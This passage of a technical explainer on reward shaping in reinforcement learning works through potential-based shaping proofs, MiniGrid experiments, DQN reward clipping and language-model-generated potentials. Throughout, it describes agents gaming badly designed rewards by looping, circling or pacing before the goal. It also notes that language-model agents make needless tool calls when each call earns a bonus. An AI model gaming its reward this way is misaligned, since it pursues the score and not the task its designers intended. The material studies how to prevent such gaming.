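| Getting nearer to the next target than before | Under 0.1 | 1.07 | Go straight to the goal |

**Rewarding forward steps only when the agent succeeds** removes the incentive to circle. The agent still has a slight incentive to delay, because a longer successful walk contains more rewarded steps, but here it gains less than 0.001 by arriving three steps late. Without discounting, each extra forward step would add 0.02, and the agent would do best to reach the goal just before the time limit. Similarly, if a language-model agent is trained on a single undiscounted score per attempt, and every tool call in a correct answer earns a bonus, an unnecessary call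 raises the score.

Even a single bonus, given only when the agent succeeds, can encourage an action too broadly. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports on agents trained with GRPO that could use a tool to zoom in on parts of an image. Adding 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used the tool increased both the benefit and the harm from using it.

The larger drawback is that rewards are delayed again. Every failed attempt earns 0, so before its first success a grid-world agent receives the same rewards as it would without shaping. Even after a success, the shaping reward takes as long as the task reward to affect the estimates for early moves. GRPO has the same problem. If all eight attempts at a question fail, their scores are equal and the agent learns nothing from them. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to training language models,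 Verma (2026) recommends giving such rewards only when an attempt succeeds to counter reward hacking, but warns that learning may not start if almost no attempt succeeds.

Language-model developers can work around this. Lin and colleagues first trained their agent on examples of successful searches, then left out questions that were too hard for it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, count rewards for individual steps only once the outcome reward passes a chosen threshold, which a designer can set below complete success. An agent that starts from random moves in a grid world has no such head start, so making the added reward conditional on the outcome removes most of the reason for adding it.

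**Capping the total reward** keeps the reward for each forward step immediate. If the cap covers no more forward steps than the shortest route needs, the agent gains almost nothing by taking longer. With a higher cap, the agent has a reason to delay reaching the goal. If the cap covers 50 steps, for example, the agent does best to collect all 50 rewards first. Setting a tight cap requires knowing roughly how long the route is, and an agent that uses up its rewarded steps walking in the wrong direction gets no further guidance in that episode. As with a one-time bonus, the agent also has to keep track of what it has already collected.

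Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, combine a cap with conditional payment. They trained a web-search agent with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and gave it a bonus of

answer reward × min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15)

A worthless answer earns no bonus, and calls after the thirtieth don't increase it. Partly correct answers earn part of the answer reward, so the agent can receive some bonus before it gets a question completely right. The answer reward has five levels, from 0 to 0.9 in equal steps, and the bonus adds at most 15%. Making more calls therefore can't earn the agent as much as improving its answer by one level. The trained agent beat its starting model on three benchmarks, but Nong and colleagues also changed how it handled long search histories, so the bonus may not have caused the improvement.

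**Rewarding an action's result** gives the most useful guidance because it distinguishes a helpful forward step from a useless one. In DoorKey, the program could reward the agent only when it gets closer to the key than it has been before in that episode, then do the same for the door and the goal. The designer has to define progress, and the program has to measure it along a path around any walls. The agent must also remember the closest it has been so far to know which steps will be rewarded.

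*SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for agents that repair software. The agent's reward is the change in a progress score, which depends on the relevant files it has found and the tests its code passes. The agent gains nothing by reopening a file it has already read in full, and if it breaks working code to earn a reward for repairing it, it takes a penalty first. A grid-world designer can do the same with distance by penalizing the agent for moving away from the goal, which the bicycle agent's reward did not do. The agent then no longer needs to remember its closest approach.

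## Adding guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping pays the agent for getting closer to the goal and charges it for moving away. With Φ(s) as the potential of state s, a move from s to s′ earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this addition does not change which policies are best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975, which he called the transformation method.

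### The theorem and its proof

If the potential is bounded and is zero wherever an episode ends, the training reward and the task reward have the same best policies.

To see why, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The step into s₁ contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the step out of it contributes −γΦ(s₁). The two cancel, and the same happens at every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

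γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends at s_N, the potential there is zero. If it never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero as N grows. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and so do the differences between their returns. A policy that falls 0.07 short of the best return under the task reward also falls 0.07 short under the training reward. The proof holds even if the potential is a poor guide to the task, and it covers environments with chance events because the cancellation happens in every possible sequence of states. When there is no discounting, Ng and colleagues also assume that every policy eventually ends the episode.

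### What happens to the Q-values

The same sum can start from any state s instead of the start of the episode. From there, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, so

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues derive this from the Bellman equation and note that it holds for the Q-values of every policy, not only the best one. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it from their Q-values doesn't change the order of those values or the gaps between them.

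In the example grid, a natural potential is Φ = −(steps left)/10, which rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the values of the best actions become:

| Position on the shortest route | Φ | Q-value, task reward only | Q-value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.0 | 0.387 | 1.387 |
| About to pick up the key | −0.7 | 0.531 | 1.231 |
| Key in hand | −0.6 | 0.590 | 1.190 |
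| Half-way from key to goal | −0.3 | 0.810 | 1.110 |
| Next to the goal | −0.1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |

The shaped values fall as the agent approaches the goal. This does no harm because a greedy agent compares only the actions available in its current state. At the start, the right first move is worth 1.387 and the wrong one 1.314, the same gap of 0.073 as before.

An online textbook chapter, also called *Reward shaping*, prints this formula with a plus sign, as Q(s, a) + Φ(s), immediately after correctly deriving that the return falls by Φ(s₀). The sign should be minus, as the last step before the goal shows. There, the agent earns a task reward of 1 and a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, for a total of 1.1. The minus sign gives 1 − (−0.1) = 1.1, while the plus sign gives 0.9. The plus sign would be right if the shaping reward were Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), but the chapter doesn't define it that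 way. The chapter's conclusion still holds, because adding the same number to every action's value preserves their order. However, a designer who used the formula to check a trained network would expect a value of −0.613 at the start of the example grid instead of 1.387.

### Loops in the example grid

Suppose the agent makes the correct first move and then undoes it, for instance by turning right and then left. The first move earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.19. Undoing it earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0. The agent is back where it started but has gained 0.19 in reward, which seems to contradict the theorem.

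It doesn't, because the profit is the same as the agent would make in any other way. Repeating the two moves for ever earns 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.0. Going to the goal also earns 1.0 in shaping rewards:

| Behaviour from the start | Discounted shaping reward | Discounted task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1.0 | 0.387 | 1.387 |
| To the goal with a two-step detour | 1.0 | 0.314 | 1.314 |
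| Back and forth for ever | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Standing still for ever | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Only the task reward separates these behaviours, but shaping gives the agent useful information from its first step. With a learning rate of 0.5 and estimates that start at 0, one update raises the estimate to 0.095 for the right first move, 0.05 for standing still and 0.005 for the wrong move. Without shaping, all three would stay at 0 until the agent reached the goal.

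Now replace the potential with a plain bonus β for every step that brings the agent closer, and no penalty for moving away, as with the agent that rode its bicycle in circles. An agent next to the goal can step onto it and earn 1 + β. It can also step back, return and step back again, which earns β on every second step and is worth 0.9β / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74β:

| Added reward | Stepping onto the goal | Back and forth for ever |
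|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.37 |
| Potential −(steps left)/10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Going back and forth gives a higher return than stepping onto the goal once β exceeds about 0.27, or about 0.02 with γ = 0.99. An agent with such a bonus would walk up to the goal and then pace in front of it. With the potential, stepping onto the goal is better by exactly 1 at any scale, because even multiplying the potential by 100 adds the same amount to the return of both behaviours.

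### Turning a sub-goal bonus into a potential

A potential can also jump at a sub-goal. Let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are:

| Event | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Picking up the key | +0.45 |
| Each further step with the key | −0.05 |
| Dropping the key | −0.50 |
| Reaching the goal | −0.50 |

The agent receives a positive shaping reward for picking up the key, and later negative shaping rewards cancel it. Over the shortest route, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0, the negative of the potential at the start. A plain bonus of 0.5 for each pickup would have made the agent pick up and drop the key forever. Here, each time the agent drops the key and picks it up again, it loses 0.095 in discounted reward.

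Taking the potential back at the goal can make learning harder, because the agent now receives 0.5 there instead of 1. If the potential were 2, the agent would receive −1 for succeeding. Finishing would still be the best choice, because the rewards for holding the key forever would add up to −2, but an agent early in training could easily learn to avoid the goal. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko, whose work with vision models is discussed below, keep the largest potential below the reward at the goal.

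Ng and colleagues tested a potential based on sub-goals in a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. They set it to −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of sub-goals already achieved and t is an estimate of the steps needed to complete the task. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, from −0.9t with no flags to −0.1t with all four. The designer can set this potential with only a rough estimate of the task's length, without knowing distances within the grid.

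According to Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024), people sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the added reward. If returns are discounted, this no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. With a potential b for holding the key, the agent would get 0 for waiting next to the goal and 1 − b for finishing, so it would never finish if b were above 1.

### What happens where an episode ends

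The condition that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode is easy to miss, because a formula for distance or progress gives every state a number, including terminal ones. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what can go wrong when an episode can end in either of two states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. In training, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the second for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

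The term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the telescoping sum causes the problem because it depends on where the episode ends, which the agent influences. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem back one step. An agent that enters a state with a potential of 1,000 just before the episode ends would keep the shaping reward for getting there. Setting the final potential to zero cancels that reward on the final step.

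Time limits also create terminal states. If the program stops an episode after 100 steps, Grześ treats the agent's last state as terminal for that episode and sets its potential to zero. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in other episodes. Suppose a designer forgets to set the potential to zero at the time limit, γ is 0.99, and holding the key has potential b. An agent that waits with the key until time runs out keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ × b ≈ 0.37b. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.914, so waiting is better when b exceeds about 2.5. With γ = 0.9, the agent would keep less than 0.00003b, which is too small to matter for any reasonable potential.

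### What the "only if" part covers

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. An added reward without the potential-based form can make a worse policy the best one in some environment, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs* that the original proof requires the designer to consider it possible for any action to lead from any state to any other. In a grid world, this would include jumps from one corner to the opposite one. A real designer knows that the agent moves one square at a time and may be unsure only about where the walls are or how often the agent slips. Jenner and colleagues proved that even with such partial knowledge, potential-based shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Their main condition is that whenever a state can lead to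 two different next states, the environment could have separate actions for reaching them.

If an added reward gives one route a higher total than another route from the same state, a task reward can favour the second route by less than that difference. Adding the two rewards then reverses the choice. To leave the best policy unchanged for every task, an added reward must therefore give the same total to every route from a given state. Jenner and colleagues proved that only potential-based rewards do this.

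To check locally whether a bonus is potential-based, one can compare pairs of two-step paths with the same beginning and end, which should earn the same total. In the example grid, the agent can end up where it started by bumping into a wall twice or by stepping forward and then back. The plain bonus gives 0 for the first path and β for the second, so it can't be potential-based. Under the potential −(steps left)/10, both paths earn 0.19 from the start.

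Despite the converse, a bonus that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. In the example grid, the shortest route remains the best policy for a wide range of one-time key bonuses, even though such a bonus is not potential-based. A designer who knows the grid well enough to work this out doesn't need a guarantee for every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, which is larger than the potential-based family.

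### Same best policy, different speed of learning

An agent can take much longer to learn with a bad potential than with none. The textbook chapter *Reward shaping* reverses the sign of a distance potential, so that it guides a Q-learning agent away from the goal. In a grid of 4 by 3 squares, the agent still found a nearly optimal policy but needed longer episodes to find it. In a larger grid, the program never finished. Ng and colleagues' theorem holds in both grids, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best policy in the time available.

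Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) ran the most thorough test of this in MiniGrid, reported in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained PPO agents on two tasks in a 9×9 grid. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening separates the start from the goal. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with a task reward of 0. Each episode used a new map and lasted at most 324 steps. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 area around and in front of them.

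Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared these additions to MiniGrid's task reward:

- a straight-line potential, which is minus the direct distance to the goal divided by its value at the start
- a shortest-path potential, which measures distance along a path around walls and lava
- a plain bonus for any reduction in the straight-line distance, with no penalty for moving away

Both potentials were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal and in lava. The program calculated them from the full map, which the agents couldn't see. Ng and colleagues' theorem is about policies that depend on the full state, but its guarantee also holds here because the shaping rewards cancel in every episode, whatever the agent sees. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the ordinary potential at the time limit. With γ = 0.99, this leaves an error of at most about 4% of the largest potential.

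They ran 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, with ten random seeds per setting. They registered the settings, measures and statistical tests of each experiment before running it, although they chose one of the experiments only after seeing a surprising result. Their main measure was the success rate averaged over the whole of training, which rewards both learning early and ending well. In LavaCrossing the results were:

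| View | Added reward | Average success during training | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | None | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| 7×7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| 7×7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| 7×7 | Plain bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| 5×5 | None | 0.44 | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
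| 5×5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| 5×5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both views. It also beat training without shaping, though the difference was only just statistically significant with the 7×7 view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and much clearer with the 5×5 view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over training without shaping.

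The difference comes from how hard it is for agents to find the opening in the lava. Without shaping, 61% of episodes in the first 50,000 steps ended in lava, but the agents soon learned to avoid it and then mostly ran out of time. In 88% of those timeouts, they never crossed the line of lava. The shortest-path potential leads to the opening, while the straight-line potential can lead to a stretch of lava that is nearer the goal. At the end of training with the 7×7 view, agents ran out of time without crossing in 6% of episodes with the shortest-path potential and 23% with the straight-line one.

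In SimpleCrossing, where agents learned well from the task reward alone, neither potential helped:

| View | Added reward | Average success during training | Final success | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | None | 0.89 | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| 7×7 | Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 97% | 0 of 10 |
| 7×7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 98% | 0 of 10 |
| 7×7 | Plain bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 |
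| 5×5 | None | 0.94 | 96% | 0 of 10 |
| 5×5 | Straight-line potential | 0.82 | 93% | 0 of 10 |
| 5×5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.65 | 68% | 3 of 10 |

With the 5×5 view, the straight-line potential significantly slowed learning (p = 0.002). Khabibullaev and Dandekar had expected shaping might help more when the agent sees less, because the potential carries information about the hidden part of the map. They measured how many steps the agents needed between crossing the line and reaching the goal, and found no detectable difference between the views, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

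These results come from one set of PPO settings and two small tasks. The potentials also require a complete map during training, which is available in a simulation but not to a robot in an unfamiliar building.

### Why the agent can earn a reward for stepping into lava

With a 7×7 view, the straight-line potential raised the share of early episodes that ended in lava from 22.5% to 53.3%. Both potentials were negative everywhere except at terminal states, where they had to be zero. Stepping into lava therefore raised the potential to its maximum and gave the agent a positive reward of −Φ(s).

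The same thing happens in the example grid if there is lava beside the route five steps from the goal, where the potential is −0.5. Stepping into the lava earns 0.9 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the best step towards the goal earns 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.5 = 0.14. The correct Q-values are 0.5 for the lava and 0.5 + 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.156 for the step forward, so an agent that has finished learning keeps to the route. But an agent whose estimates all start at 0 doesn't yet know about the later rewards, so it compares 0.5 with 0.14 and learns to walk into the lava.

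As the agent discovers the remaining shaping rewards on the route, its estimate for the step forward also rises to 0.5, and reaching the goal then breaks the tie. In the experiment, the shortest-path potential also increased early deaths, but by much less with the 7×7 view. The straight-line potential probably did more damage because it also rewarded agents for walking up to the lava.

Adding a warning near the lava did not help. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the straight-line potential by about 0.12 on squares next to lava, so agents lost reward for entering them. An agent that then stepped into the lava got the 0.12 back, because the potential returned to zero. The opening is in the same row as the lava, so the penalty also applied to the only way across. Early deaths stayed about the same, at 56.3%, and average success went from 0.45 to 0.47.

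A designer can put the penalty in the task reward instead. In the example grid, a penalty above 0.36 for entering the lava five steps from the goal would make the step forward look better from the beginning. If the lava were next to the start, the penalty would have to exceed 0.81. This changes the task itself, so it needs the same care as any hazard penalty when every route carries some risk.

### The bonus that failed in all 20 runs

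The plain bonus used the same straight-line distance as one of the potentials, and none of the 20 agents that received it learned either task. When they followed their greedy policies, they moved in loops in nearly every episode.

In MiniGrid, going back and forth between two squares takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round twice. One round trip earns at most about 0.118. With γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth about 2.0, while reaching the goal in 20 steps is worth about 1.7, including bonuses. The failure is therefore consistent with these returns and needs no explanation specific to PPO. In an episode that ran out of time, the agent collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 in shaping reward under the straight-line potential.

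These agents also had the lowest early death rate in LavaCrossing, 7.7%, so a designer who monitored only accidents would have picked their reward even though it taught them nothing useful.

### Loops that the returns don't explain

Three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential and the 5×5 view never learned SimpleCrossing, although every agent without shaping did. The three moved in loops until time ran out. The other seven averaged about 0.93 over training, roughly as well as agents without shaping, so the low overall average of 0.65 comes from the three failures, not from slow learning across all ten.

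Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a side effect of discounting. The shaping reward for one step splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets measures progress. The rest is positive whenever the potential is negative, so the agent earns a little on every step, even for standing still, and more when it is far from the goal. In the example grid, standing at the start earns 0.1 per step. Without discounting, this adds up to 10 over 100 steps, while the shortest route earns 2.45, including the task reward. With discounting, the shortest route earns more than standing still, 1.387 compared with 1.0. A designer who plots undiscounted training rewards would therefore see an agent that stands still score about four times as high as one that takes the shortest route.

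PPO also estimates returns from short stretches of experience instead of using the exact discounted return of a whole episode, and in this experiment the program rescaled the rewards as training went on. Consistent with the suspicion, the agent in the failed runs collected more undiscounted training reward in episodes that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

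To test whether this side effect caused the loops, they added 1 to the potential everywhere except at terminal states, so that standing still earned a small negative reward instead of a positive one. They then trained ten more agents. Two of the ten again never learned, and average success was 0.61, no better than with the original potential. The greedy policies looped in 47% of episodes, compared with 41% before, a difference well within the noise. The change also made the final step into the goal less rewarding, because the guidance subtracted a potential of nearly 1 at that step. Half the agents were still failing almost every training episode after 500,000 steps.

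The cause is therefore unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar mention that it could be the part of PPO that predicts future reward. This part has to learn values that include −Φ(s), but the potential Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map, and an agent that sees only a 5×5 grid of squares often can't tell where it is. The rescaling of rewards is another possible cause. They tested neither explanation, and they tried the raised potential only in SimpleCrossing. We therefore don't know whether it would reduce early deaths in lava, where it would penalize the agent for stepping in instead of rewarding it.

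### Potentials that change during training

The proof so far assumes that a state keeps the same potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, identified this as a limitation of earlier proofs and extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The shaping reward becomes

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the potential at time t. The cancellation still works as long as the agent loses, on leaving a state, the same potential that it gained on entering it. If a program raises the potential of a state from 0.2 to 0.5 while the agent is there and subtracts the new number when it leaves, the agent loses 0.3 for no reason. Updating the potential only between episodes avoids this.

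With a changing potential, an agent can start without any knowledge of the task and get better guidance as it learns. Adamczyk and colleagues did this by basing the potential on the agent's own value estimates. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that this method helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. How fast a potential can change before it destabilises the learner is still unresolved, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

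### Potentials written by AI models

Potential-based shaping suits guidance from an unreliable source, because errors in the potential can slow the agent down but can't change the best policy. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's score as the potential. The model scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing its current sub-goal. They checked the guarantee on a three-state task with four different potentials, one of which had values 10 to 20 times the task reward, and the best policy stayed the same with all four.

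However, their check doesn't meet Grześ's condition that the terminal state have a potential of zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a value of 0.71 at the start. It should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The extra 0.81 is the discounted potential of the terminal state. In this small task, a terminal potential below about −1.7 would have made the agent avoid finishing.

Their formula also scores both states of a move against the old sub-goal. When the agent picks up the key and its sub-goal changes to opening the door, it might gain a score of 1 for the finished sub-goal and then lose only 0.2, its score on the new one. The remaining 0.8 is a bonus for finishing the sub-goal, and nothing guarantees that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Scoring the new state against the new sub-goal would make the gains and losses cancel again. Hounwanou and colleagues switched the shaping off in their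 MiniGrid trial because querying the model about twice per step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The trial therefore gives no evidence about how well such scores guide an agent.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained agents with a machine-made potential. A vision-language model compared pairs of camera images and chose the one closer to a goal described in words. A second network learned a potential from these choices, with values limited to between 0 and 0.9, below the task reward of 1. The agents controlled simulated robot arms and learned with SAC, an algorithm for continuous movements that trains both Q-values and a policy.

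The model's choices were correct in 48% to 75% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same image. On the five tasks where its choices were better than chance, agents with the potential learned faster than agents with only the task reward. On the other two, where its choices were at chance level, agents with the potential did slightly better. When Müller and Kudenko instead added a reward learned from such choices directly to the task reward, it interfered with learning on three of those five tasks. With chance-level choices, returns could fall below those from the task reward alone. These comparisons used five runs per setting.

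They then replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents per rate to open a door. When every answer was wrong, the potential encouraged agents to stay away from the goal, and these agents started out worse than agents without shaping. They still learned to open the door and had overtaken the unshaped agents by the end of training, possibly because even bad guidance made them explore more.

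## Fitting the rewards to DQN

The calculations so far assume that the agent ends up with the correct Q-values for the rewards its designer wrote down. With DQN, this assumption can fail because the program may alter the rewards before the network learns from them, the network's starting estimates influence the agent's early choices, and the network gives the same Q-values to situations with identical inputs. As a result, one DQN agent can reach the goal while another with the same reward table walks into the lava.

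### Reward clipping

Atari rewards range from single points to thousands, and Mnih and colleagues wanted to train on every game with the same settings. In 2013 they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. Their 2015 version of DQN instead changes rewards above 1 to 1 and rewards below −1 to −1, and leaves values in between unchanged. People call both rules reward clipping, but the first turns a shaping reward of 0.1 into 1, while the second leaves it at 0.1. The software library Stable-Baselines3 uses the first rule by default, according to its *Atari Wrappers* documentation.

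Suppose the designer of the example grid pays a bonus for every pickup of the key, worth a tenth of the reward at the goal. With γ = 0.9 this is safe, because the threshold is about an eighth. Clipping can remove the difference:

| Designer's rewards | Capped at 1 | Replaced by sign |
|---|---|---|
| Key 0.1, goal 1 | Key 0.1, goal 1 | Key 1, goal 1 |
| Key 1, goal 10 | Key 1, goal 1 | Key 1, goal 1 |

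Once the two rewards are equal, the bonus is eight times the threshold, so the agent gets the most reward by dropping the key and picking it up again forever.

Replacing rewards with their signs also inflates step penalties. With a step penalty of 0.01 and a lava penalty of 1, going to the goal is worth 0.322 and entering the lava is worth −0.919. After the replacement, every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, as does the step into the lava, so going to the goal is worth −5.74 and entering the lava is worth −1.9.

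Even potential-based shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when DQN clips the rewards. With the potential −(steps left)/10, standing still at the start earns 0.1 and the right first move earns 0.19. Clipping turns both into 1, so standing still for ever is worth 10, while the ten steps to the goal are worth 6.51. A designer who needs clipping can avoid this by clipping only the task reward and then adding the shaping reward.

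*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping makes the reward for knocking down one pin the same as for ten. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez et al., 2016) points out that an agent trained on clipped rewards mostly maximises how often it is rewarded, which happens to suit many Atari games. It doesn't suit Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth 1,600 points but the agent values it no more than a pellet.

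### Keeping large and small rewards apart

Without clipping, large rewards produce large errors, which cause large changes to the network. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculate that doubling the size of the targets quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers. As a result, a learning rate that suits one game is far too high or too low for another.

Their method, Pop-Art, rescales the targets during training. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets and trains the network on (target − mean) / standard deviation. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 10, the program also divides the weights of the last layer by 10, so the Q-values don't jump. They tested it with Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games. The agent performed at least as well as with clipping on 32 of them, but much worse on some others. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to hunt ghosts.

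Pohlen and colleagues compress the Q-values instead, using

h(z) = sign(z) (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

A value of 1 becomes 0.42 and a value of 100 becomes 10.05, so the network predicts values that differ by a factor of about 24 instead of 100, and larger values stay larger. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this transformation as the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari.

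The compression preserves the best policy only if actions have predictable results. Suppose one route always earns 40, and another earns 100 or nothing with equal probability. The second is better because it earns 50 on average. But the network learns the average of the compressed values, which is 5.80 for the first route and 5.02 for the second, so the agent chooses the first. MiniGrid's actions are predictable by default, but a grid where the agent slips could produce this error.

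Many newer agents predict a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns, as *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The designer has to choose the range these returns cover. If it runs from −10 to 10, the agent can't distinguish a route worth 20 from one worth 100. A very wide range can also cause problems, since *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports unstable training when a range that the agent could adjust started out too wide.

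### Starting from zero

A neural network's first Q-values are usually close to 0. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with one state and two actions, worth 0.1 and 1. If a greedy agent tries the worse action first, that action's estimated value rises above 0 and the agent repeats it for ever.

Subtracting 0.5 from both rewards solves the problem. With a learning rate of 0.5, trying the worse action now lowers its estimate from 0 to −0.2. The other action's estimate is still 0, which is higher, so the agent tries that action next and that action's estimate rises to 0.25. A penalty for each step has the same effect in a grid, which is why it speeds up exploration in Koenig and Simmons's theorems. A bonus for an ordinary move makes the agent repeat whatever it did first.

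Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, tested this with DQN on four MiniGrid tasks and on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved on plain DQN in ten runs per setting. They also tried a bonus for unfamiliar situations, meant to encourage exploration. The usual positive bonus made DQN perform worse than no bonus. At the start of training everything is unfamiliar, so the agent gets the bonus wherever it goes and has little reason to try something else. The bonus helped when they subtracted a constant from it so that it was never positive.

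Subtracting 0.5 from every reward adds a step cost of 0.5. This is well above 0.28, the step cost at which dying in the lava becomes the best policy in the example grid, even with a lava penalty of 1. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 5 instead of 0.5 on the step that ends the episode would correct this, because the discounted return of every behaviour, including wandering forever, would then fall by exactly 5.

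Optimistic estimates also may not last in a neural network. Rashid and colleagues show that training on a few inputs can lower the estimates for inputs the network has never received. They therefore add C/(N + 1)ᴹ to the network's output for each action, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. With C = 1 and M = 2, an untried action gets an extra 1, an action tried once 0.25 and an action tried twice 0.11. Their DQN-based agent uses these sums both to choose actions and to compute targets, and it did better on sparse-reward tasks than versions that used only a novelty bonus. The drawback is that the method needs a way to count visits when the inputs are images.

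Large step penalties also make accurate values slow to learn. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, wandering indefinitely has a value of −100, and the network has to move its estimate there from 0 in small updates. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes an Atari game with large negative rewards on every step, where the average value estimate took up to 500 million frames to become accurate.

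### A potential as a set of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves the equivalence Murphy mentions between potential-based shaping and starting values in a table. The proof compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with any table of estimates and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other receives no shaping reward, but its starting estimates are higher by Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

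One move in the example grid shows why. Take the potential −(steps left)/10, γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5:

| | Agent with shaping | Agent with Φ as starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the right first move | 0 | −1 |
| Reward received | 0.19 | 0 |
| Best estimate in the next state | 0 | −0.9 |
| Target | 0.19 | −0.81 |
| Error | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| New estimate | 0.095 | −0.905 |

The second agent's starting values alone add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error. The two tables still differ by Φ(s) throughout learning, but this difference is the same for all actions in a state. An agent that picks actions by comparing Q-values within a state therefore behaves identically in both cases, even if it sometimes acts at random, as DQN does. Wiewiora concludes that a designer using a table should set the starting values and leave the rewards unchanged.

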